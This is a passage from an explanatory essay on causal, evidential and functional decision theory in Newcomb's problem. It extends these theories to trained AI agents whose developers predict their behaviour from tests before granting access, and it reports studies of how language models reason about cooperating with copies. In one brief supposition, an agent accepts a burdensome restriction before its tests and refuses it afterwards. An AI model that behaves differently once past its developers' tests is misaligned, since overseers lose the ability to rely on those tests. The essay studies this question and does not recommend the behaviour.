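As before, half of all people are disposed to take one box, and both their acts and the predictor's readings match their dispositions 99.5% of the time. Suppose also that half of all people have a procedure that recommends one box, that the other half have one that recommends both, and that 90% of each group have the matching disposition. With the usual prizes, the expected payoffs are:

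| Variable we set | Set to one box | Set to both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Disposition | $995,005 | $5,995 |
| Decision procedure | $896,104 | $104,896 |
| Prediction | $1,000,500 | $500 |

The first row repeats the earlier causal calculation, in which setting the act does not change the prediction. Setting the disposition leaves both of its outgoing arrows in place. Someone with a one-boxing disposition finds the million 99.5% of the time and takes the extra $1,000 the 0.5% of the time she acts out of character, so her expected payoff is 0.995 × $1,000,000 + 0.005 × $1,000 = $995,005. The figures for the procedure are averages of the figures for the two dispositions, weighted 90 to 10. Only the predictor, or someone who tampered with the forecast, could set the prediction.

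In this graph, anything that influences the disposition affects the payoff only through the disposition, and the same is true of the procedure. Observing either variable therefore gives the same expected payoff as setting it, so evidential and causal theorists agree on the middle two rows and disagree only about the act. If a causal theorist could justify evaluating her disposition instead of her act, she would have a causal reason to take one box.

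### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), argues that causal decision theorists should take one box without giving up their theory. An ordinary graph of a decision leaves out the beliefs, desires and intentions from which the agent acts. Spohn calls these her decision situation, and he includes it in what he calls a reflexive model:

prediction ← decision situation → act

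Barnett's thesis on policy-based decision theory, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, describes how Spohn next reduces the reflexive graph to a simpler one for the agent to use when she deliberates. Spohn deletes the decision situation and draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. He denies that this arrow represents backward causation, and justifies drawing it on the grounds that the deleted decision situation was a common cause of the act and the prediction.

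If the new arrow preserves the original correlation, setting the act in the reduced graph gives $990,050 for taking one box and $10,950 for taking both, using the figures above. These match the evidential scores, even though the calculation uses the do-operator.

The reduction needs defending, because nobody would delete air pressure from the barometer graph and draw an arrow from the dial to the storm. Barnett thinks Spohn is motivated, as he is, by the idea that the agent controls the common cause in Newcomb's problem. But Barnett finds the account incomplete. The earliest decision situation in Spohn's graph has only one possible value, with probability 1, and Spohn leaves the description of other values to later work. Without them, it is unclear what would change if the agent decided differently.

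*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches one-boxing, but by adding noncausal knowledge to a causal graph. This avoids the need to explain an arrow that looks like backward causation. However, a causal theorist can ask why knowing about a noncausal link should affect her choice.

### The output of a decision function

*Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes supposing a change in the physical circuitry that links an agent's senses to her behaviour from supposing a change in the output of the algorithm that the circuitry carries out. In Newcomb's problem, both suppositions favour one-boxing if the predictor has scanned her brain. They can favour different choices when she plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who has never scanned her but runs the same algorithm. Changing her circuitry would not affect the other player, but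 if the algorithm's output were different, both players would choose differently.

Functional decision theory uses the algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results:

prediction ← output of decision function → act

Each option a has the score E(U | do(F = a)), the expected payoff U after setting the output F to a.

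In Newcomb's problem, functional decision theory gives the same scores as evidential decision theory and so recommends taking one box, although it calculates the scores differently. In Fisher's smoking example, the gene does not compute or model the agent's decision, so supposing a different output from her decision procedure leaves her risk of cancer unchanged. Functional decision theory therefore recommends smoking, without relying on the tickle defence.

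Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two reliable calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say the calculators' behaviour depends subjunctively on the function they compute. They treat ordinary causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

Treating a decision procedure's output as something one can intervene on extends causation well beyond its ordinary sense. Woodward's conditions for an intervention require something to bring about the change. A doctor can change who takes a drug, but nobody can change what 6288 + 1048 equals, or what a fixed function returns for a given input. An agent can suppose that the function returns something different, but no event could make it do so.

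If the function returns "one box", it does so necessarily, so supposing that it returns "both boxes" is contradictory. Barnett points out that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could derive an arbitrarily high payoff for the option the agent rejects.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning from impossible suppositions, but they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. This shows that people can reason from impossible suppositions, but it doesn't show how to draw the theory's graph. Pearl's methods work out causal dependencies from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say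 that nobody yet knows how to do the same for noncausal ones.

### A variable for every mechanism

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, offer a way to compare these proposals. They give each variable a second variable for its mechanism, which fixes how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of the act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the way the predictor arrives at her forecast depends on that rule:

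decision rule → act → payoff

decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

The graph no longer needs a separate disposition to explain why act and prediction agree. Let A be the act, R the decision rule and o whatever the agent has observed. The main theories then calculate different quantities:

- Evidential decision theory: E(U | A = a, o)
- Causal decision theory: E(U | do(A = a), o)
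- Functional decision theory: E(U | do(R = r)), with arrows for logical dependence as well as physical causation

As in the earlier graphs, conditioning on the act gives information about the prediction, but setting the act does not. Setting the rule changes the prediction through the arrows that lead out of the rule.

The formula for functional decision theory also leaves out the agent's observations. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor supplies the million if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent who considers her observations will take both boxes, since the million is already either there or not. If the predictor is 99% accurate, such agents average $11,000. Agents who leave the $1,000 if and only if they see the million average $990,010.

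MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory "updateless" if it evaluates decision rules without conditioning on what the agent has observed. They distinguish six theories by whether each is updateless and whether it conditions, intervenes in a physical model or intervenes in a logical one. In the last column of the table, the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with identical source code.

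| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, using observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

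Updateless causal decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because the agent's rule physically influences the prediction. But it recommends defecting against an identical opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, because physically changing one player's rule doesn't change the other's. A causal theorist who evaluates her rule can therefore justify taking one box without appealing to logical dependence, but she needs more than physical causation to justify cooperating with a copy.

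In Barnett's theory, the intervention sets the agent's policy, which he identifies with the earliest physical system that implements her decision procedure. He imagines a professor who writes a complete algorithm on a whiteboard, which two students copy into two machines. The writing causes both machines to act as they do, so the theory recommends that each machine cooperate with the other. If the professor instead asks each student to build a machine with their favourite decision theory, and they happen to choose the same algorithm, neither machine's policy causes the other's act, so the theory no longer recommends cooperating. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating in both cases.

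MacDermott and colleagues also consider how an agent could learn the probabilities she needs. An experiment like the earlier one with coin tosses would be enough for causal decision theory. For the updateless causal theory, an experimenter could randomly assign decision rules rather than acts. MacDermott and colleagues know of no corresponding experiment for functional decision theory, even in principle.

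### Teaching everyone the same theory

In his June 2026 model, Sjölander takes the standpoint of a policymaker who can influence how people decide, for example through education. He measures a decision theory by the average payoff if everyone were made to follow it, which is a hypothetical intervention on a whole population.

Sjölander first considers problems in which a person's decision theory affects her payoff only through her act. If people's beliefs about the relevant payoffs are correct, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone act alike, including evidential decision theory. His own proposal, personal decision theory, does best in these conditions. Under it, each agent maximises her own payoff instead of the population average, which helps when an act benefits some people and harms others.

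Newcomb's problem can violate the condition, because the predictor may detect the theory itself, perhaps from eye movements or neural activity:

prediction ← decision theory → act

Sjölander also draws arrows from background traits, such as age and education, to the theory and the prediction. He assumes that people's beliefs are correct, that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box, and that any two theories that recommend the same act to everyone lead to the same predictions. Causal and personal decision theory both recommend two boxes, so they do equally well.

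Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when everyone follows causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal agents gain the $1,000 but lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average. Causal decision theory therefore does better if

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

This threshold of a tenth of a percentage point also appeared in the tickle defence, where it applied to the remaining correlation between choice and prediction. Here it applies to the effect of the theory on the prediction, which can be zero even when the correlation is strong. Suppose that graduates tend to take both boxes and the predictor looks only at diplomas:

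prediction ← education → decision theory → act

If half the population have diplomas and everyone learns evidential decision theory, they will all take one box, but the predictor will still leave half the boxes empty. They will average $500,000, compared with $501,000 if they had all learned causal decision theory. Suppose instead that the predictor detects the theory, and expects 90% of people to take both boxes if everyone has learned causal decision theory, and 10% if everyone has learned evidential decision theory. Causal agents then average $101,000 and evidential agents $900,000.

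A predictor's accuracy alone therefore does not show that setting the decision procedure would change her prediction. That also depends on what information she used. A functional decision theorist would presumably take both boxes when the predictor relies on diplomas, since a diploma does not model the theorist's decision.

Sjölander adds that a theory that randomises could sometimes do better than one that always recommends the same act. For example, the best theory might recommend taking both boxes with a small probability if that hardly affected the prediction.

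A committed two-boxer can accept all these results. She can agree that schools should teach one-boxing if the predictor detects people's decision theories, and still take both boxes when she faces the choice herself. Her theory of individual choice still recommends two-boxing, even when a policymaker would do better to teach people something else.

### Who does the intervening?

Sjölander's policymaker would be making a genuine causal intervention if she changed how people decide and the change was independent of the other causes of their payoffs. So would an experimenter who randomly assigned decision rules to people before the predictor examined anyone. Both act on other people, and do so before the prediction.

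Most proposals for a single agent change only what she supposes. Spohn has his agent set her act in a graph with an added arrow, but he denies that the act influences the earlier prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their agent as intervening on her function's output, but they treat the resulting scenarios as tools for comparing options, not as beliefs about the world. MacDermott and colleagues use interventions to classify calculations, and their classification does not require any agent to intervene.

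Barnett comes closest to saying that the agent herself intervenes. He holds that when she chooses one box, she also chooses to have been the kind of agent who takes one box, and that this choice influences the prediction through her policy.

### An agent who is already deciding

One objection is that the agent acquired her disposition before the predictor examined her, so she can no longer set it. Joyce allows that a two-boxer may wish she had been the type of person who takes one box, but says the prediction is fixed whatever type she is. With the earlier figures, someone disposed to take one box can expect $995,000 from one box and $996,000 from both. Someone with the opposite disposition can expect $5,000 from one and $6,000 from both. The disposition to take one box is much better to have, but taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case.

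Barnett replies that a policy is a list of what the agent does in each decision problem, so if she is free to choose her act in this problem, she is free to choose that entry in the list. This is true of the list, but the predictor examined an earlier physical state, such as that of the agent's brain. Her choice can be evidence of that state without having caused it. In Barnett's model, the act matches the policy with certainty, which makes the choice better evidence about the policy but gives the agent no influence over the past.

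If choosing an act gave an agent control over an earlier cause, it would be hard to say where that control stopped. In a deterministic world, the early state of the universe also fixes what she will do. Barnett's definition excludes that state because the state does not implement her decision procedure. Under the same definition, an artificial agent controls its original program but not its programmer. However, he concedes that the boundary can look arbitrary in the smoking example. If the gene counted as part of the smoker's policy, she would evaluate smoking as though she could choose her gene, and would abstain.

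Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to precommitment. An agent who knew about the boxes in advance would bind herself to take one before the predictor examined her. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. Barnett agrees that she should take one box but gives a counterexample to this principle. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but she gets $100 off if she preregistered last year. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. If she can't remember whether she preregistered and thinks the probability is p, joining is worth

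$50p − $50(1 − p) = $100p − $50.

She should not join if p is below one half, even if preregistering would have been sensible. Barnett's theory gives the right answer because it treats the preregistration as independent of her present policy. But a two-boxer can likewise treat her disposition as independent of her present choice, since it was also settled earlier and she may not know what it is.

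Functional decision theory offers a reply that does not require the agent to affect the past. If the predictor modelled the agent's decision function accurately, the model and the agent give the same output for the same reason. An agent who plans to seem like a one-boxer and then switch at the last moment has a function that returns "both boxes", and an accurate model would have returned that too.

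This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to fool the predictor, but a causal theorist can take both boxes without hoping to. To show that she is wrong, Yudkowsky and Soares need her to compare a scenario in which the opaque box is probably empty with one in which it is probably full. They can make this comparison in their graph only because the prediction depends on the output of her decision function, and she can deny that this logical dependence gives her any influence over what the box contains.

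## Learned agents whose developers predict their choices

In a learned agent, the decision procedure is the trained policy, which assigns a probability to each act for each input. Developers actually change this policy whenever they train the agent differently. They also test the agent to predict how it will behave in use, and may use those predictions to decide how much to entrust to it. If they do, the policy is a common cause of the agent's choice and the circumstances it faces, as in Newcomb's problem, although here the predictor is a company relying on tests.

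### Access that depends on a prediction

Suppose a company trains agents to repair customers' databases. Careful agents make a backup before they change anything. The company tests each agent on practice repairs and gives it full access to the customer's systems only if it predicts that the agent will make backups:

training → policy → backup → successful repair

policy → test behaviour → prediction → access → successful repair

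Half the policies are careful. An agent with a careful policy makes a backup 90% of the time, and the company predicts that it will 90% of the time. For careless policies both figures are 10%. Once the policy is fixed, the agent's departures from it and the company's mistakes are independent. Repairs succeed 80% of the time with full access and 40% of the time without it, and a backup adds 10 points in either case. For 1,000 agents, these invented rates give:

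| | Successful repairs with backup | Successful repairs without backup |
|---|---|---|
| Careful policies | 387 of 450 (86%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Careless policies | 27 of 50 (54%) | 198 of 450 (44%) |
| All policies | 414 of 500 (83%) | 236 of 500 (47%) |

The raw gap is almost 36 points. Agents that make a backup have full access 82% of the time, compared with 18% for the rest, and this difference accounts for 0.64 × 40 = 25.6 points. The backup itself accounts for the other 10. Averaging the two rows with the adjustment formula gives 70% under do(backup) and 60% under do(no backup).

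Such an agent can therefore affect an outcome even if its act is not an intervention. Making a backup raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points whatever the agent's policy. But the policy that led to the backup also influenced the agent's access, so the act violates Woodward's condition M3 and is confounded under Papineau's definition.

Holding the policy fixed removes the confounding because the policy is the only common cause of the act and the prediction. If the company used the same written instructions in testing and deployment, and some wordings made agents more careful, the wording would be another common cause, and the analyst would have to hold it fixed too.

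A company that chose at random how to train each agent would be intervening on the policy. Agents with careful policies succeed 85% of the time and agents with careless ones 45%, so the policy's effect is 40 percentage points, of which 32 come from better access and 8 from more frequent backups. The company needs the 40-point figure to decide how to train its agents. A causal theorist would use the 10-point figure for an agent that already has its access and is deciding whether to make a backup.

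So far, both decision theories recommend the backup. Suppose the backup also delays the repair, and the agent counts the delay as equal to losing 20 points of success. The evidential score still favours the backup by about 16 points, but the causal score is now against it by 10 points. The theories disagree whenever the agent counts the delay as equal to losing more than 10 points and less than 36.

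### A policy that always does the same thing

Many policies are deterministic, at least when developers switch off random sampling, so they always do the same thing given the same input. If careful policies always make a backup and careless ones never do, two cells of the table are empty. The remaining success rates are 86% and 44%, and developers cannot use comparisons within a policy to find how much of the 42-point gap is due to the backup.

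The company might still find out how backups affect repairs by comparing agents with the same access. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, so some careful agents have limited access and some careless ones have full access. With full access, repairs succeed 90% of the time with a backup and 80% without; with limited access, the rates are 50% and 40%. Holding access fixed blocks the same path that holding the policy fixed would have blocked. But if the predictions were perfect as well, every agent with full access would make a backup and no other agent would, so this comparison would fail too.

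The company would then have to change something, such as by overriding some agents' outputs or handing out access by lottery. A lottery would not change the agents' behaviour, but it would make their backups interventions under Papineau's definition, because nothing would connect the backups with access any longer.

### Random draws inside the agent

A language model usually computes a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and the software draws one at random. Suppose an agent with a careful policy makes a backup whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.9. If the number is independent of the agent's access, the act is unconfounded among agents with that policy, and within that group it is an intervention on Papineau's definition. It does not meet Woodward's M1 if the draw is the intervening event, because the draw alone does not determine the act. A draw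 of 0.5 leads to a backup under a careful policy but not under a careless one. Across all policies, the act remains confounded and the raw gap is still 36 points.

Exploration can meet the stricter requirement. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which acts work well, but many such agents occasionally explore by ignoring what they have learned and picking an act at random. Suppose each repair agent decides whether to make a backup solely by coin toss on 10% of its jobs, and those jobs succeed 70% of the time with a backup and 60% without. Someone who pooled these jobs with the rest and couldn't tell them apart would still find a gap of about 33 points.

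The random number generator is part of the deployed system, so in a sense the agent performs this intervention. But the agent's comparison of its options does not determine how the coin lands, just as it did not determine the muscle twitches in Schwarz's example. The agent can decide to toss a coin and follow the result, but this decision may itself be confounded. For example, if careful policies were more willing to toss coins, tossing one would be a sign of full access, even though the result would not be.

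The company must also be unable to predict the draw. Computers generally produce pseudo-random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the company knew the seed, it could work out the draw in advance and base access on it. The seed would then influence both the act and the access, so the act would be confounded even within a single policy.

### What rewards teach a predicted agent

Exploration reveals the effect of an act under the agent's current policy, which can mislead an agent whose surroundings respond to the policy itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with self-driving cars. If a car chose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, careful driving would probably look worthwhile. But once people know that a type of car always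 drives carefully, they may cut in front of it, which makes its journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full and the transparent box is worth 5, so the average rewards are:

| Probability of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both boxes | Average reward |
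|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

The agent finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever its policy. As the agent learns to take both, the predictor fills the box less often. The agent's average earnings fall towards 5, though it could have earned 10 by always taking one box.

Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy selects is optimal given that the agent has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes. An agent that stops exploring early may keep taking one box because it never learns that taking both yields 5 more.

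The agent may also fail to settle on any policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where both cities are equally attractive, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. An agent that takes the act it ranks highest, except when it occasionally explores, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it cannot settle on that policy.

In Newcomb's problem, the same learning rule can produce the choice that either decision theory recommends, depending on whether the predictor foresees the agent's random draws. If she predicts each act with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way she fails to anticipate, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. The agent's average rewards would then match the evidential scores, so it would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI systems, which can act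 pseudo-randomly even when someone who has read their code knows the probabilities.

The database company could run into this problem if it retested its agents as they learned. When a backup subtracts 20 points for delay and adds 10 for success, an agent finds through exploration that skipping the backup gains 10 points. An agent that learns to skip backups moves from a careful policy, which averages 85 − 18 = 67 points, to a careless one, which averages 45 − 2 = 43.

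The developers' method of assigning rewards also affects how the agent behaves. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer who calculates the expected value of their actions. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. Suppose the company scored each backup before the repair was finished. If it used the raw success rates, it would give backups a higher score despite the delay. If it used the causal effect, it would give them a lower score. An agent that learned only from scores based on the raw success rates could learn to make backups without doing any evidential reasoning itself.

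The later paper *Extending Environments* describes environments that keep a copy of the agent and use it to work out how the agent would behave after a different history. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the environment uses the copy to determine what the agent would have done if all its rewards so far had been zero. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

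### An agent's own acts as evidence

Some systems learn to act by predicting what an expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail, using an example in which one of two boxes holds a prize. An expert knows which box it is and always opens it, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as evidence of the prize's location, as it would the expert's, it assigns probability one to having found the prize. The correct probability is P(prize | do(pick)), which is one half.

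In a longer example, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model initially gives arm 3 a 20% chance of being best, then pulls it and wins nothing. If the model treats its own pull as evidence from the expert, the pull multiplies the odds by 6 and the loss divides them by 3, so the probability rises to 33%. Each further losing pull of arm 3 doubles the odds, and after five losses the probability is 89%. If the model treats its pull as an intervention, only the loss changes the odds, and one loss lowers the probability to 8%.

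Ortega and colleagues tested each method in three runs of 20 pulls. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, two runs settled on a poor arm. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten pulls. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the mistake because it does not treat an agent's choice of action as evidence about the task. Language models trained only to predict text can make this mistake, since a model may treat a sentence it has just produced as if a well-informed person had written it. Developers trained the best-known language models this way in 2021, but they now usually add reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, so the argument applies less directly to current systems.

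This remedy does not work for an agent whose developers have predicted its choices. The model's pick is independent of the prize because the model chose without the expert's knowledge, but in the database example, the agent's act and its access both depend on its policy. An agent that doesn't know its policy and notices that it has made a backup should raise its probability of full access from 50% to 82%, so it would be a mistake to treat the past act as an intervention.

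*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes agents that handle this correctly. The agents act repeatedly in an environment whose hidden state influences both their actions and their observations. The causal agent treats its next act as an intervention but its past acts as evidence about the hidden state. While deciding whether to make the backup, it would put the chance of full access at 50%, and after making it, at 82%. An evidential agent would already use the 82% when it evaluated the option of making the backup.

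There are two evidential theories of this kind, because an evidential agent can condition either on its next act or on its whole plan. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent may pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that conditions on its whole plan intends not to pet the kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next act has no such evidence yet, so it pays for the test. The causal agent pays for the test and also pets the kitten. There is only one causal theory because supposing a future intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state, which here is whether the agent has the parasite.

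A causal agent can also have a reason to change its own later behaviour if it can do so before the prediction. In another of their examples, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. Once it has signed, taking one box is dominant. If the predictor has not yet made her prediction, a causal agent will sign, because signing causes her to predict that it will take one box. An agent in the database company might likewise accept a burdensome restriction before its tests but refuse it afterwards.

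The results depend on what the modeller includes in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that if the modeller represents the same probabilities without any uncertainty about a hidden state, the causal agent behaves like the evidential agent that conditions on its next act. In the database example, this would mean leaving the policy out of the graph and making access appear to respond to the backup, which would raise P(success | do(backup)) from 70% to 83%. The do-operator removes confounding only if the graph includes its source. Everitt and colleagues regard what belongs in the hidden state as an open question.

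These agents, which have deterministic policies, also illustrate the difficulty with such policies. An agent cannot condition on an act to which it gives zero probability, so its model of itself must give some probability even to acts it will never perform.

### Learning from an inclination

An agent that can't observe its policy may still be able to observe what it is inclined to do. In 2015, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, showed that a learner can exploit this. A casino has two slot machines. Which one a gambler prefers depends on whether he is drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking, although he doesn't realise this. The casino knows, and it sets the payouts so that the machine he prefers is always the worse one:

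| | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Gamblers play the machine they prefer | 15% |
| A coin decides which machine they play | 30% |
| Gamblers play the machine they don't prefer | 45% |

An inspector who assigns gamblers to two machines at random finds that both pay 30%, the legal minimum. An observer who watches gamblers choose for themselves finds that both pay 15%. The machines look equal in both cases, and an ordinary learning algorithm does no better than choosing at random. The solution is to ask how often a gambler inclined towards one machine would win on each. A learner can measure this by pausing before it acts, noting its inclination, and then choosing a machine at random.

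Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays. A standard method won about 150 fewer plays than always choosing the better machine would have. The shortfall was about 11 for a method that took the inclination into account, and about 1 for a method that also started with records of what gamblers win on the machines they prefer. Later researchers extended the approach to more complicated cases.

The repair agents could use the same method. Suppose an agent's policy proposes an act and, after the company has fixed the agent's access, a coin toss determines whether the agent follows the proposal. Among agents inclined to make a backup, repairs succeed 83% of the time when the agent makes one and 73% when it does not. Among the others, the rates are 57% and 47%. The inclination is evidence about access, much as a tickle would be, and comparing agents within each group gives the correct effect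 of 10 percentage points.

However, the method works only while the predictor responds to the inclination rather than the final choice. If the casino learned that its gamblers had started to reverse their preferences, it could change the payouts to match. Developers who test a complete agent will see any habit it has of overriding its inclinations, and that habit is part of the policy they are predicting.

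A learner that has only other agents' records needs a reason to apply them to itself. Johnston and colleagues begin with models that assign a distribution over outcomes to each act and make no further causal assumptions. A decision maker could then treat her act as an intervention if outcomes responded to acts in the same way in every case, and independently across cases, but Johnston and colleagues find that this assumption is often implausible. In the database example, the assumption is reasonable for jobs where a coin flip decided about the backup, but not for jobs where the agent's policy did.

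They think a weaker assumption, which they call precedent, is generally more plausible. Under precedent, earlier agents have already done whatever the decision maker can now do, and someone has recorded the results. To conclude that her act counts as an intervention, the decision maker also needs to assume that the mechanisms in the causal model are independent of one another, and to observe a particular conditional independence in the data. So when developers have screened an agent, a long record of similar agents doing similar things is not enough to show that its act counts as an intervention.

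### What language models say about predicted choices

Researchers have begun to ask language models about problems of this kind. According to the research institute Epoch AI, a team at Redwood Research created a test called DTBench, which has 407 questions about decision theory with objectively correct answers and another 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, the AI company Anthropic found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, a trend that Oesterheld and others first reported in 2025.

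Evidential decision theory and functional decision theory give the same answer to some of the attitude questions. In an online comment on Opus 4.7's answers, Cooper lists 13 such questions on which the model did not fully agree with the shared answer. One resembles the smoking example. Evidential decision theory with the tickle defence and functional decision theory both recommend the equivalent of smoking, but the model chose the equivalent of abstaining. A score on such questions therefore measures agreement with particular answers and does not necessarily show that a model applies one theory consistently.

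Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices as well as opinions. They had nine language models play a Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers for each score. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With similarity scores, the results varied:

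| Models | Response to higher similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Cooperation rises from 0% to 100%, and becomes complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

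The models' written reasoning helps to interpret these figures. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision maker it could not influence, as a causal theorist would. Other models read the score as the probability that both players would make the same choice and used it to calculate expected payoffs. These models also had to assume what the other player would do when the choices weren't matched. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If a player who doesn't match always defects, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once the score exceeds 33%. If that player instead does the opposite of the first player, the score must exceed 71%. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually made the first assumption.

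A model's written reasoning does not prove how it reached its choice. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to identify the arguments in each answer. This shows how often an argument appeared alongside a choice, but not whether the argument produced the choice. To test that, researchers would have to change the reasoning and keep the rest of the input the same.

A model's reasoning and choice do not show whether its act is correlated with the other player's. If GPT 5.4 mini played against an exact copy with the same input and no random sampling, the two would always make the same choice, even if both wrote that their decisions were independent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake, responding to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, so their cooperation in those games did not track any real similarity.

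The repair agents could make either mistake. One might write that its backup is an intervention, and another that its backup is a sign of full access. But the company tested the policies that produced both statements. Whether either backup is confounded depends on how the company used those tests and on which random draws, if any, it failed to foresee.
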